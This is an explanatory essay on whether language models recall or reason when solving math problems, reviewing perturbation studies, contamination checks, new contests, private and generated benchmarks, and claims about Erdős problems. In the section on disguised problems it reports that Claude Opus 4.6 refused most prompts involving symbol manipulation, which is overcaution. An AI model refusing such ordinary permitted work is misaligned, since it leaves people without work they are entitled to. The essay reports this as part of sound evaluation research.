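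Recall is harder to separate from latent computation. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the activations of nine open models to estimate when each had settled on the correct answer. The estimate and the written text agreed about whether the model had reached the answer at only 61.9% of steps. Most mismatches came at steps where the estimate had stopped changing, and replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged. This is good evidence that models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer, but either recall or internal arithmetic could produce that signal.

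Models can settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning, even when memory gives them little help. Lanham and colleagues showed this with generated sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and so did models of a given size on easier sums. A model might have seen some of the shortest sums in training, but it is very unlikely to have memorized many particular sums of 8 or 16 numbers.

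Comparing old problems with matched new ones would help distinguish recall from latent computation. Suppose a researcher stops the model after it has only restated the book problem, whose answer is 160, and does the same with the notebook variant, whose answer is 270. If the model answers 160 to the original but can't answer the variant, it probably remembered the original. If it answers 160 to both, the evidence of recall is stronger. If it gets both right, latent computation is the better explanation. Over many problems, recall would appear as higher accuracy on the old problems than on the new ones when the model is stopped early, and this gap might close as the model writes more.

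Liu and colleagues came closest to this comparison. They changed one number in each school problem and found that the old answer came up less often with reasoning than without it. But they compared only these two conditions, so the result doesn't show how far into the reasoning the old answers persist.

A steep curve doesn't rule out recall, since a model may have to write out a memorized solution to reach the answer. If a researcher stops such a model halfway, it will fail just as a model that is calculating would. Answers can also depend heavily on the text in a test of factual knowledge. Among the MMLU subjects in Jia and Mu's study, inserted errors propagated most often in global facts, at 53.7%, perhaps because a model that is unsure of a fact is easily misled.

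A correct answer that contradicts the model's written reasoning, as in an AIME case discussed later, suggests recall more strongly than an answer the model settles on early. Settling early is not enough to identify recall, because a capable model is also likely to do so on a problem that is easy for it.

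## Changing the details of known problems

Stopping a model early separates recall from latent computation only if the researcher also tests a changed version of the problem. Many researchers change the problem but let the model reason as usual, then check whether its score drops. A drop can mean different things depending on what they changed.

### Four changes to one problem

In the book problem, 6 books make a stack 12 inches thick, each inch holds 80 pages, and the average book has 160 pages. Here is what three idealized models would answer after each of four changes:

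| Change | Correct answer | Model that recalls the answer | Model that recalls the solution | Model that works it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New wording: Maria piles up 6 tomes | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| New numbers: 5 notebooks, 15 inches, 90 pages per inch | 270 | 160 | 270 | 270 |
| Irrelevant fact: 2 of the books are paperbacks | 160 | 160 | 160 or 240 | 160 |
| Broken method: each book, not each inch, holds 80 pages | 80 | 160 | 160 | 80 |

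Rewording a problem detects recall only if the model has stored the exact wording. Nwadike and colleagues reserve the term "memorization" for this case, but Lan and colleagues found with the Zero-CoT Probe that models can often recall a memorized answer even after the problem is paraphrased. Changing the numbers makes a memorized answer wrong, but a model that has memorized the solution method can still apply it to the new numbers.

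Adding an irrelevant fact leaves the answer at 160, so a model that has memorized the answer still gets it right. The change instead tests whether a model tends to use every number in a problem. Such a model might subtract the 2 paperbacks and divide 960 by 4, which gives 240.

Only the last edit makes the memorized solution wrong. But a hasty reader might miss the changed word, and a careful one might take it for a typo, since the thickness of the stack no longer matters.

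### Early results

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by rotating the directions in spatial problems. GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse under the changed rules, with or without written reasoning, though usually better than chance. A separate check showed that GPT-4 had generally understood the new rules, so misreading doesn't explain its lower scores. The models' skill depended on practice with the usual rules, but people's skill often does too, so the drop doesn't show that the models lacked a general method.

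In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known study of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They then generated 50 variants of each question, which gave them 50 sets of 100. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between sets, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model.

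Mirzadeh and colleagues then added irrelevant facts to the variants. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. The researchers suggested that models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

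### Chance and harder arithmetic

Some of these differences are no larger than chance would produce. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)/N). Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the variants, so the standard deviation of its score on a set of 100 questions would be 3.8 points. Across 50 such sets, chance alone would typically put the best and worst scores about 17 points apart, which is enough to explain a spread of 15 points.

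ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistics tutorial, makes this point and also tests whether the drops are statistically significant. Tested individually, only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. But the scores of models from different families tended to drop together. A paired test across seven models, one from each family, gave a p-value of 0.047 with the largest version of each model and 0.078 with the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general drop. The drop from adding irrelevant facts was significant for every model.

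A real drop can also come from harder arithmetic. In one template, about toys, the original total is 62, but the variants use totals between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial measured how often two models make mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths. From this it estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three steps of the toy problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original, and 82.1% of the time with GSM-Symbolic's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall 5.9-point drop. For Llama3-8B, the larger numbers lowered the estimate by less than a point. However, one template isn't enough to determine how much of the whole drop comes from arithmetic.

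Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, looked at all 100 templates. They found that the variants do contain larger numbers overall, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match the ranges. They reran 20 of the open models and fitted a statistical model to the answers:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + uₜ + b·v + c·γ

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, uₜ is how easy template t is, and v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term γ measures the size of the numbers by adding up their base-10 logarithms. For the book problem, γ is log 6 + log 12 + log 80, or 3.76. For the notebook variant it is 3.83, so by this measure the two are well matched. (It takes no account of how awkward a particular multiplication is.)

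The uₜ term pairs each variant with its own original. Some templates are much harder than others, and the pairing keeps those differences from obscuring the effect of the change. Without the γ term, Długosz and colleagues found a significant change in 8 of the 20 models. When they added γ, the change was no longer significant in four of those eight. For two others, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they could find was reliance on patterns learned in training.

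The re-analysis weakens the original claim but doesn't refute it. With only 100 original questions, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so a real drop of 5 points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The re-analysis also left out OpenAI's models and any with more than 30 billion parameters.

### Ambiguous rewriting

The effect of adding irrelevant facts remained statistically significant, but some of those facts may have been relevant. For example, a reader told that five kiwis are small may reasonably wonder whether to count them.

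*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and with GPT-4o, which had fallen from 94.9% to 63.0% in the original study. The original problems with irrelevant facts were never released, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, scores fell about as much as they had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which added facts were truly irrelevant and kept only 117 problems. One rejected fact was that a review had changed three of a basketball player's shots from 3-pointers to 2-pointers, which could well change the total. On those 117 problems, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

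GPT-4o's drop also vanished, so the improvement came more from cleaning up the test than from better models. The selection may be circular, though, because a language model chose which problems to keep and may have thrown out the facts that mislead language models, including some that wouldn't mislead a person. A second AI judge kept 36% of the problems, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two often disagreed, but the drop was close to zero with either selection.

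A baseline from people who have seen neither version would help. If they also do worse on the changed version, that version is harder or less clear, and only a model's additional drop needs another explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a change of names wouldn't confuse a schoolchild who understood the math. Giving schoolchildren both versions would test this claim.

Researchers can also check the variants by giving them to a strong model, as Liu and colleagues did with Gemini 2.5 Flash in their multilingual study. The model usually gave the same answer to more than 95% of the paraphrased problems and to fewer than 10% of those with an edited number, as it should. This check catches edits that make a problem unsolvable or fail to change its answer, but it can miss changes in difficulty, because a strong model may solve both versions easily even when one is harder for a weaker model.

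### Edits that break the usual method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo et al., 2025) made two versions of each of 279 of the hardest MATH problems. The simple edit, usually to the numbers, kept the original method valid, while the hard edit changed just as little text but made the method fail. Both edits changed the answer.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
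| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B, an older math model, shows how recall affects scores in this design. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. After simple edits to the problems, it scored 7.3% and 7.8%, respectively. Harder arithmetic would have lowered both scores, so the training-set score almost certainly fell because the model could no longer rely on recall.

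The first three models in the table are reasoning models, and simple edits barely changed their scores. Memorized answers therefore added little to those scores. Hard edits lowered their scores by 14 to 16 points, but these edits are designed to make the problems harder, and that alone could account for much of the drop.

To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read through wrong answers. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. When the three sit together, the second presenter is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. It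 was right in half of 20 attempts, so it could solve the problem, but not reliably.

Huang and colleagues sampled 20 errors per model and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this sort of memorization. If the 40% held for all of o1-mini's errors on the hard versions, memorization would account for about 9 percentage points of its error rate on them. This is only a rough guess because the sample is so small.

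RoR-Bench avoids much of the difficulty problem because its edited problems are generally simple. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 158 short Chinese puzzles, most at elementary-school level, and changed a few words in each. In one original, two cars 300 km apart drive toward each other, and the solver has to find when they meet. In the edited version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The last column gives scores when the prompt also said that the problems contained no mistakes and that the model should take them literally.

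| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, with instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with long reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

The instruction tests whether the models had noticed the changes and treated them as typos. Such misreadings seem to explain part of o1's drop but little of DeepSeek-R1's. Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could solve, which widens the gap a little, but by nowhere near 60 points. Thirty-two of the edited text problems have no solution, and a model may try to answer them because nearly every problem it was trained on has an answer. Even if o1 failed all 32, they would account for only 20 of the 70 points it lost on the edited set.

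There is still good evidence that these models followed familiar solutions where they didn't apply. Long reasoning didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoid this error. A human baseline would help here too, ideally with separate groups for people who know the classic puzzles and people who don't, since habit may also mislead people who know them.

### Reasoning models since 2025

*RIDE* (2025) rewrote contest problems to make them harder. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% on both the original and rewritten AIME 2024 problems, and 100% on both versions of a set from the easier AMC. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 16.7% to 3.3% on AIME and from 60% to 32.5% on AMC. GPT-5 declined too. Since the rewrites are meant to be harder, a drop could have several causes. A steady score is informative because a model that depended on remembered solutions should have done worse. But AIME has only 30 problems, so Gemini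 could be slightly worse at the rewrites without its score showing it.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) disguised the text of math problems in 13 ways, such as writing it along a winding path. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while some open models dropped to zero on certain disguises. Gemini solved 99% of AIME 2024 when the path ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 52%, mainly because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and refusals don't show whether a model is recalling or reasoning.

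These disguises leave the answers unchanged, so a model that can decode the text of an AIME 2024 problem can still recall its answer. The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini therefore show that the models can reliably read the disguised text, but not that they solved the problems by reasoning rather than recall.

For the strongest models, rewording a problem or adding irrelevant facts now lowers scores by a few points, though the drop from irrelevant facts shrank largely because the test was cleaner. Changing the numbers already made little difference to the reasoning models in *MATH-Perturb*. It is less clear whether models still apply familiar methods to problems where those methods fail, because the *MATH-Perturb* and RoR-Bench scores above are for models released by early 2025, and RIDE is designed more to make problems harder than to set such traps.

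### Scoring memorization by consistency

Logic puzzles make it easier to control difficulty, because a program can write, alter and solve them. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. Ann must be the knight and Bob the knave. If Bob instead says that at least one of them is a knight, the answer reverses, but the puzzle takes about the same amount of work to solve.

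Their memorization score is

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

where Acc is accuracy on the original puzzles and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 40 of those remain solved, CR is 40/90 and LiMem is 0.9 × 50/90 = 0.5. A low score is a good sign only if accuracy is high. A model that solves 3 puzzles in 100 can't score above 0.03, whatever it has memorized.

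The score also needs a baseline, because unreliability alone can raise it. A model that has memorized nothing and solves any puzzle, original or changed, 80% of the time would have a CR of 0.8 and a LiMem of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Xie and colleagues therefore compared puzzles the models had trained on with puzzles they hadn't.

They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. GPT-4o-mini got nearly all the easier training puzzles right. LiMem reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight characters, and it was generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones. Changing the logic lowered accuracy more than changing the wording, except when the puzzle redefined knights as liars. Accuracy then fell to nearly zero, probably because the usual meaning of the word was so familiar.

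The models also got better at new puzzles as they memorized more. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes, even when the training data contained answers without worked steps. Over the course of training, LiMem rose while the share of solved puzzles that failed after a change fell. This can happen because LiMem is that share multiplied by accuracy, and accuracy was rising. If accuracy goes from 40% to 90% while the share falls from 70% to 50%, LiMem rises from 0.28 to 0.45. A model with a high LiMem score can therefore still have real and growing skill.

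### Training models from scratch

With most models, researchers can only guess how far a variant is from the training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training their own models on strings of letters. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and learned two operations. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string as its reasoning.

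The models got both the reasoning and the answer exactly right 100% of the time on familiar combinations of operations, 0.01% of the time on new combinations of familiar operations, and 0% of the time on combinations with an unseen operation. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters. Extra or missing symbols in the question also reduced performance.

A model's written steps can mislead, as a test with two text operations shows. One operation shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. The order doesn't affect the result, so APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. Models trained on one order and tested on the other always wrote the wrong intermediate string but the right final answer.

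Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ measures how far the test data differ from the training data, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The bound is only an upper limit, and once Δ reaches 0.5 it is at least B, which the loss can't exceed anyway. A wholly new combination of operations has a Δ of 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the models fail there, but it doesn't predict that they will.

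The headline figures also understate how much the models got right. On new combinations of known operations, the average edit distance was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, so most of the output was correct. The models generalized quickly after training on new examples amounting to about 0.015% of the training data. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that success depends on having seen similar patterns, but it could equally mean that the models already had most of the skill and needed only a few examples to apply it.

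The main objection is that results from small models trained on a handful of letter tasks may not apply to large models. Training on only three combinations of two operations does little to teach a model that operations can combine freely, whereas the ordinary text and code used to train large models contain a great many combinations. Zhao and colleagues partly answer this by fine-tuning Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B on their tasks, with similar results. But fine-tuning also tests what a model learns from narrow data rather than from broad pretraining. Claude Opus 4.5's results on Greenblatt's random arithmetic suggest that broad training can teach a model to combine familiar operations in new ways.

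## Testing on problems the model cannot have seen

A changed problem always has an original, and a model that remembers the original's solution may be able to reuse it. Researchers can avoid this by testing models on problems written from scratch. They then need some assurance that no copy reached the training data. Three designs provide it in different ways:

| Design | Why the problems should be new to the model | How the guarantee ends |
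| --- | --- | --- |
| Exam after the training cutoff | Nobody had released the problems when training ended | The organizers publish the exam, and later models train on it |
| Private test | The writers keep the problems off the internet | Copies reach developers through shared access or through testing itself |
| Problems made by a program | There are too many possible problems to memorize | Developers train on output from the same program |

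None of these designs guarantees that the ideas behind the problems are new.

### GSM1K

An early private test showed that some models' scores on school arithmetic were too high. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one with a set number of steps. The answers in the resulting benchmark, GSM1K, are also about as large as those in GSM8K.

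Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the two sets were equally hard. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1K picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1K problems, so the new problems may be slightly easier. A third check used models too old to have trained on GSM8K, but it is weak because the largest version of GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

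The table shows the recall gap, or accuracy on GSM8K minus accuracy on GSM1K. All the models could write out their reasoning.

| Model family | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yi (01.AI) | 3.5 points | 8.0 points |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| Mistral | −0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI) | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | −2.2 | 0.9 |
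| Gemini (Google) | −3.8 | 0.6 |

For a model that scores about 80%, the standard error of the gap is 1.6 points, so a gap of 1 or 2 points means little for a single model. A pattern within a family is more convincing, and every Phi model did better on the old problems, as did every Mistral model except the most capable, Mistral Large. Mistral Large probably solved new problems so reliably that having seen the old ones made no difference, since Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral removed GSM8K from the training data of that one model. Similarly, Qwen2.5-Math's memorized GSM8K answers stopped mattering once it could reason in writing.

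Models with large gaps could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 had a gap of 6.3 points but solved 50.4% of the new problems.

The gaps depend on the prompt, so the near-zero figures for the leading models are less certain than they look. When Zhang and colleagues used different worked examples, the gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the gap for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.5 to 3.5. A gap can also arise without leaked questions, because a developer who picks the version of a model with the best GSM8K score will favor whichever one happens to suit GSM8K.

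To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies that run them. They kept a few finished problems out of GSM1K in case the rest leaked this way. They promised to publish everything by June 2025, so GSM1K no longer guarantees that newer models haven't seen the problems.

### Old and new contests

Math contests use new problems every year, and organizers check them for originality. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, usually runs models on a contest within hours or days of the event. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues argue in *MathArena* (2025) that developers could not add the problems to a model's training that quickly.

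They also compared models' scores on AIME 2024, which was widely available online, with their scores on AIME 2025. Because one year's exam may be harder, they used human results to estimate how much a model's scores should differ. If contestants at a given percentile scored 10 points higher in 2024 than in 2025, they expected a model at that percentile to do the same. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher. The gaps between actual and expected scores were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

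Memorization is by far the best explanation for QwQ's result. The smaller differences are less certain because every model took the same two exams. If the 2024 problems suited language models better than people, all the models would have beaten the prediction.

The new contests also provide some of the best evidence that reasoning models are better at math. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as its chat model V3. V3 scored 25.0% on AIME 2025 and 13.3% on HMMT, while R1 scored 70.0% and 41.7%. DeepSeek released both models before the contests took place in February 2025, so R1 could not have memorized the exams, though it may have been trained more on contest math.

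R1 could have remembered similar problems. Balunovic and colleagues had an AI search agent look for earlier versions, and it found 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems online in a similar form. They describe these as mostly easy problems that don't affect the overall results. Even if R1 recalled the one HMMT problem and V3 didn't, this would explain only 3 points of the 28-point gap between them.

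### How precise a 30-problem exam is

A new exam may be free of contamination and still give an imprecise score. For a model that scores 80% on 30 problems, the formula applied earlier to GSM-Symbolic gives a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073

or about 7 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 66% to 94%. Comparing scores on two such exams adds the uncertainty of both, which gives a standard error of about 10 points. A 10-point difference between one model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 could easily be chance.

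MathArena has each model attempt every problem four times and treats the results as 120 separate answers, which lowers the standard error to 3.7 points. This accounts for luck in how the model answers these 30 problems, but not for luck in which problems the organizers chose. If a model solves the same 24 problems on every attempt, the extra attempts add no information about how it would do on another exam, and the standard error is still 7 points. Halving that error would take 120 different problems.

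Comparing two models on the same exam is more precise, because both get the same easy and hard problems. MathArena therefore compares models problem by problem when ranking them.

### Olympiad proofs in 2026

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has only six problems, but it requires full proofs, so remembering or guessing a final answer is not enough. The 2026 exam took place on March 21 and 22. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the model's training data ended before the exam and reports a score of 97.6%, or about 41 of 42 points.

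That figure is an average over ten attempts at each problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each proof, three models graded it, and the lowest grade counted. Two of the graders were Claude models, which may have favored another Claude model, but the third, Gemini, found no fault in 58 of the 60 proofs. Anthropic also ran the procedure on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and got 42.3%, compared with MathArena's 47.0%. So the differences in testing and grading changed the score by about 5 points, much less than the 55 points between the two Claude models.

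Models from other companies have also scored well, though the figures come from MathArena, not the developers. Enterprise DNA, a data-training company, reported that MathArena's leaderboard showed 95.24% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro shortly after the exam. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on MathArena, gives 98% for GPT-5.5. This score is evidence about unseen problems only if OpenAI stopped collecting the model's training data before March 21.

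The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) took place in July, after Claude Opus 5's stated knowledge cutoff of May 2026. The model wrote four solutions to each of the six problems, and a panel of three models judged all 24 correct. Anthropic also had human experts grade one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and they gave all six full marks. On IMO 2025, the best model in MathArena's test, GPT-5, averaged 16 of 42 points, even though it could pick its best proof from 32 attempts at each problem.

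*Beyond Benchmarks* warns that proof contests this small can track the field's progress but can't reliably rank models. The rise from 16 points to 42 is still large enough for them to show, even allowing for different problems and graders. Memory of the exam can't explain the rise, though better knowledge of olympiad methods may have contributed.

A contest also stops being useful when models solve nearly all of it. MathArena has since added ArXivMath, a set of questions with definite answers taken from the latest math papers. On the 49 questions from June 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools. The guarantee that a model hasn't seen the material is short-lived, because the papers are already public when the test begins and the next model may train on them.

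### Private tests and who has access

FrontierMath is a private benchmark of very difficult math problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and received many of the problems and solutions, while Epoch held others back. Balunovic and colleagues cite Epoch's account of this arrangement when they object that private benchmarks are unfair if their makers give only some organizations access.

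How much OpenAI's access to the problems matters depends on the model's score. Suppose Epoch withheld a quarter of the problems. If an OpenAI model scored 50%, recall of the problems OpenAI received could explain the whole score. If it scored 98%, it would have failed only 2% of the problems. Even if all of those were withheld problems, it would still have solved 92% of the withheld set (1 − 0.02/0.25), which recall of the other problems couldn't explain.

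Developers can also see a private test when they run it themselves. RiemannBench, from the company Surge AI, consists of 25 private problems in research-level math. While testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found and corrected minor errors in the reference answers. The corrections probably made the scores more accurate, but they also show that Anthropic had the answers. Such a test stays unseen by later models only if the developer keeps the problems and answers out of the training data.

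### Abstract puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, with as little help from prior knowledge as possible. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model sees about three pairs of colored grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on puzzles it doesn't publish. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

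The model has probably seen the puzzle format before, even if the puzzles themselves are new to it. The foundation publishes practice puzzles of the same kind and allows developers to train on them. In 2024 it reported that OpenAI had trained its o3 model on many of them. A high score can therefore reflect practice with colored grids and the rules that puzzle writers tend to choose, as well as a general ability to find patterns.

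ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions or stated goals. A model has to work out by experiment what its actions do and how to win, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 1.5%. Opus 5's drop from 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 would be expected if practice with the format had helped there. But the games also require long sequences of actions, and a model can win and still lose points for wasted moves, so the drop doesn't show how much practice helped.

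### Problems made by a program

A program can generate new problems on demand. Greenblatt's random arithmetic works this way, as does RandomCalculation, which Wu and colleagues built to study reinforcement learning. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 44 kinds of task, from simple statistics to Sudoku. Its program fills in the details of each problem at random, and a solver finds every valid answer, so the scoring doesn't depend on a person having solved the problem correctly.

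Each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. Even if a model had trained on 10¹² different examples of one task, the chance that they included a particular test problem would be at most

10¹² / 10¹⁵ = 0.001

or 0.1%. This makes recall of a stored answer very unlikely, but it does much less to rule out recall of a solution. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, and the program can label the pegs with any of 26 characters. Changing the labels creates new problems by this count, but the same procedure solves them all.

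To see what happens when a developer trains on the generator, Srivastava and colleagues trained five models on 66,000 of its problems and tested them on new ones. Accuracy rose by 27–38% on the easy and medium tasks and by 10–15% on the hard ones. Because the test problems were new, a search for exact copies in the training data would have found nothing. As with the MuSR mysteries, the models had become better at this type of problem, and the score alone wouldn't show whether they had improved at other types.

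*BeyondBench* also argues in its slides that fixed benchmarks greatly overestimate ability, because models that score over 90% on GSM8K solve only about 50% of equivalent generated tasks. But the generated tasks include Sudoku and graph coloring, which are not equivalent to the school word problems in GSM8K, so the lower scores may just mean that the tasks are harder.

### Checking with a web search

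Researchers can test whether a benchmark's answers have leaked by running it with and without web search. If the answers are online, search should raise the score. On BeyondBench, search added only 0.3%, while letting models run code added 15% to 55%. The answers are therefore probably not online, as expected for problems that a program has just generated. The check is more useful for a private test, where researchers may not know whether copies have leaked.

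A gain near zero doesn't prove that a model's training was clean, because training data can include licensed or deleted material that a search engine won't find. Search also can't detect practice on similar problems. The five models trained on BeyondBench problems improved substantially, even though the answers to their test problems were not online. The result is more convincing if the same model, with the same search tool, does much better on a test whose answers are known to be public, because otherwise the model may be bad at searching.

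A large gain from search doesn't prove a leak either, because search can also supply background facts and methods. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. Anthropic had blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had still found it on such a site, so most of the 8-point gain probably came from legitimate research or running code.

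Turning off search can also help show how much a model has memorized. The answers to BrowseComp questions are hard to find online, so a model without search should do badly unless it has memorized them. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly with search and extended thinking off. In some of the longer responses, the model worked out the answer from other facts it had memorized. Among responses of up to 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorized answers. With search and reasoning on, the model scored 86.9%, so memorized answers could account for only a small part of that score.

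## Unsolved research problems as evidence

Someone already knew the answers to most of the exams and private tests described so far. Nobody knows the answer to an open research problem, so a correct solution looks like the best possible evidence that a model isn't relying on recall. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody had published a solution before the model produced one.
2. The model produced the solution itself.
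3. Therefore, the model did not recall the solution.

The first premise fails if an old paper contains a solution that later mathematicians overlooked. The second fails if a person supplied the key idea, if the model found the solution through a web search, or if it solved an easier problem than the one intended. Even when both premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the finished solution, because the model may still have recalled the decisive step from a paper about a different problem.

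### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists more than 1,200 of them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) quotes the post, which has since disappeared.

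Bloom called this a misrepresentation. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and "open" on Bloom's site means only that he hasn't seen a solution. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Sawhney was checking the literature with ChatGPT when it turned up a lost solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find nine more. If the model found these papers online, as Olson says, the solutions came from neither memory nor reasoning. Researchers who test models on open problems therefore have to control web access as well as training data.

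The same mistake can happen when a model writes its own proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 to prove Erdős problem 333 in December 2025. Barreto announced it as possibly the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

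Barreto and Price had better luck in January with problem 728, which is about divisibility. Nobody could find an earlier solution, though people did find similar results with similar proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously. However, the model made little progress when Barreto and Price told it that the answer was unknown, so they made the problem sound easier. That may have kept the model from stopping early, but it provided no mathematical ideas.

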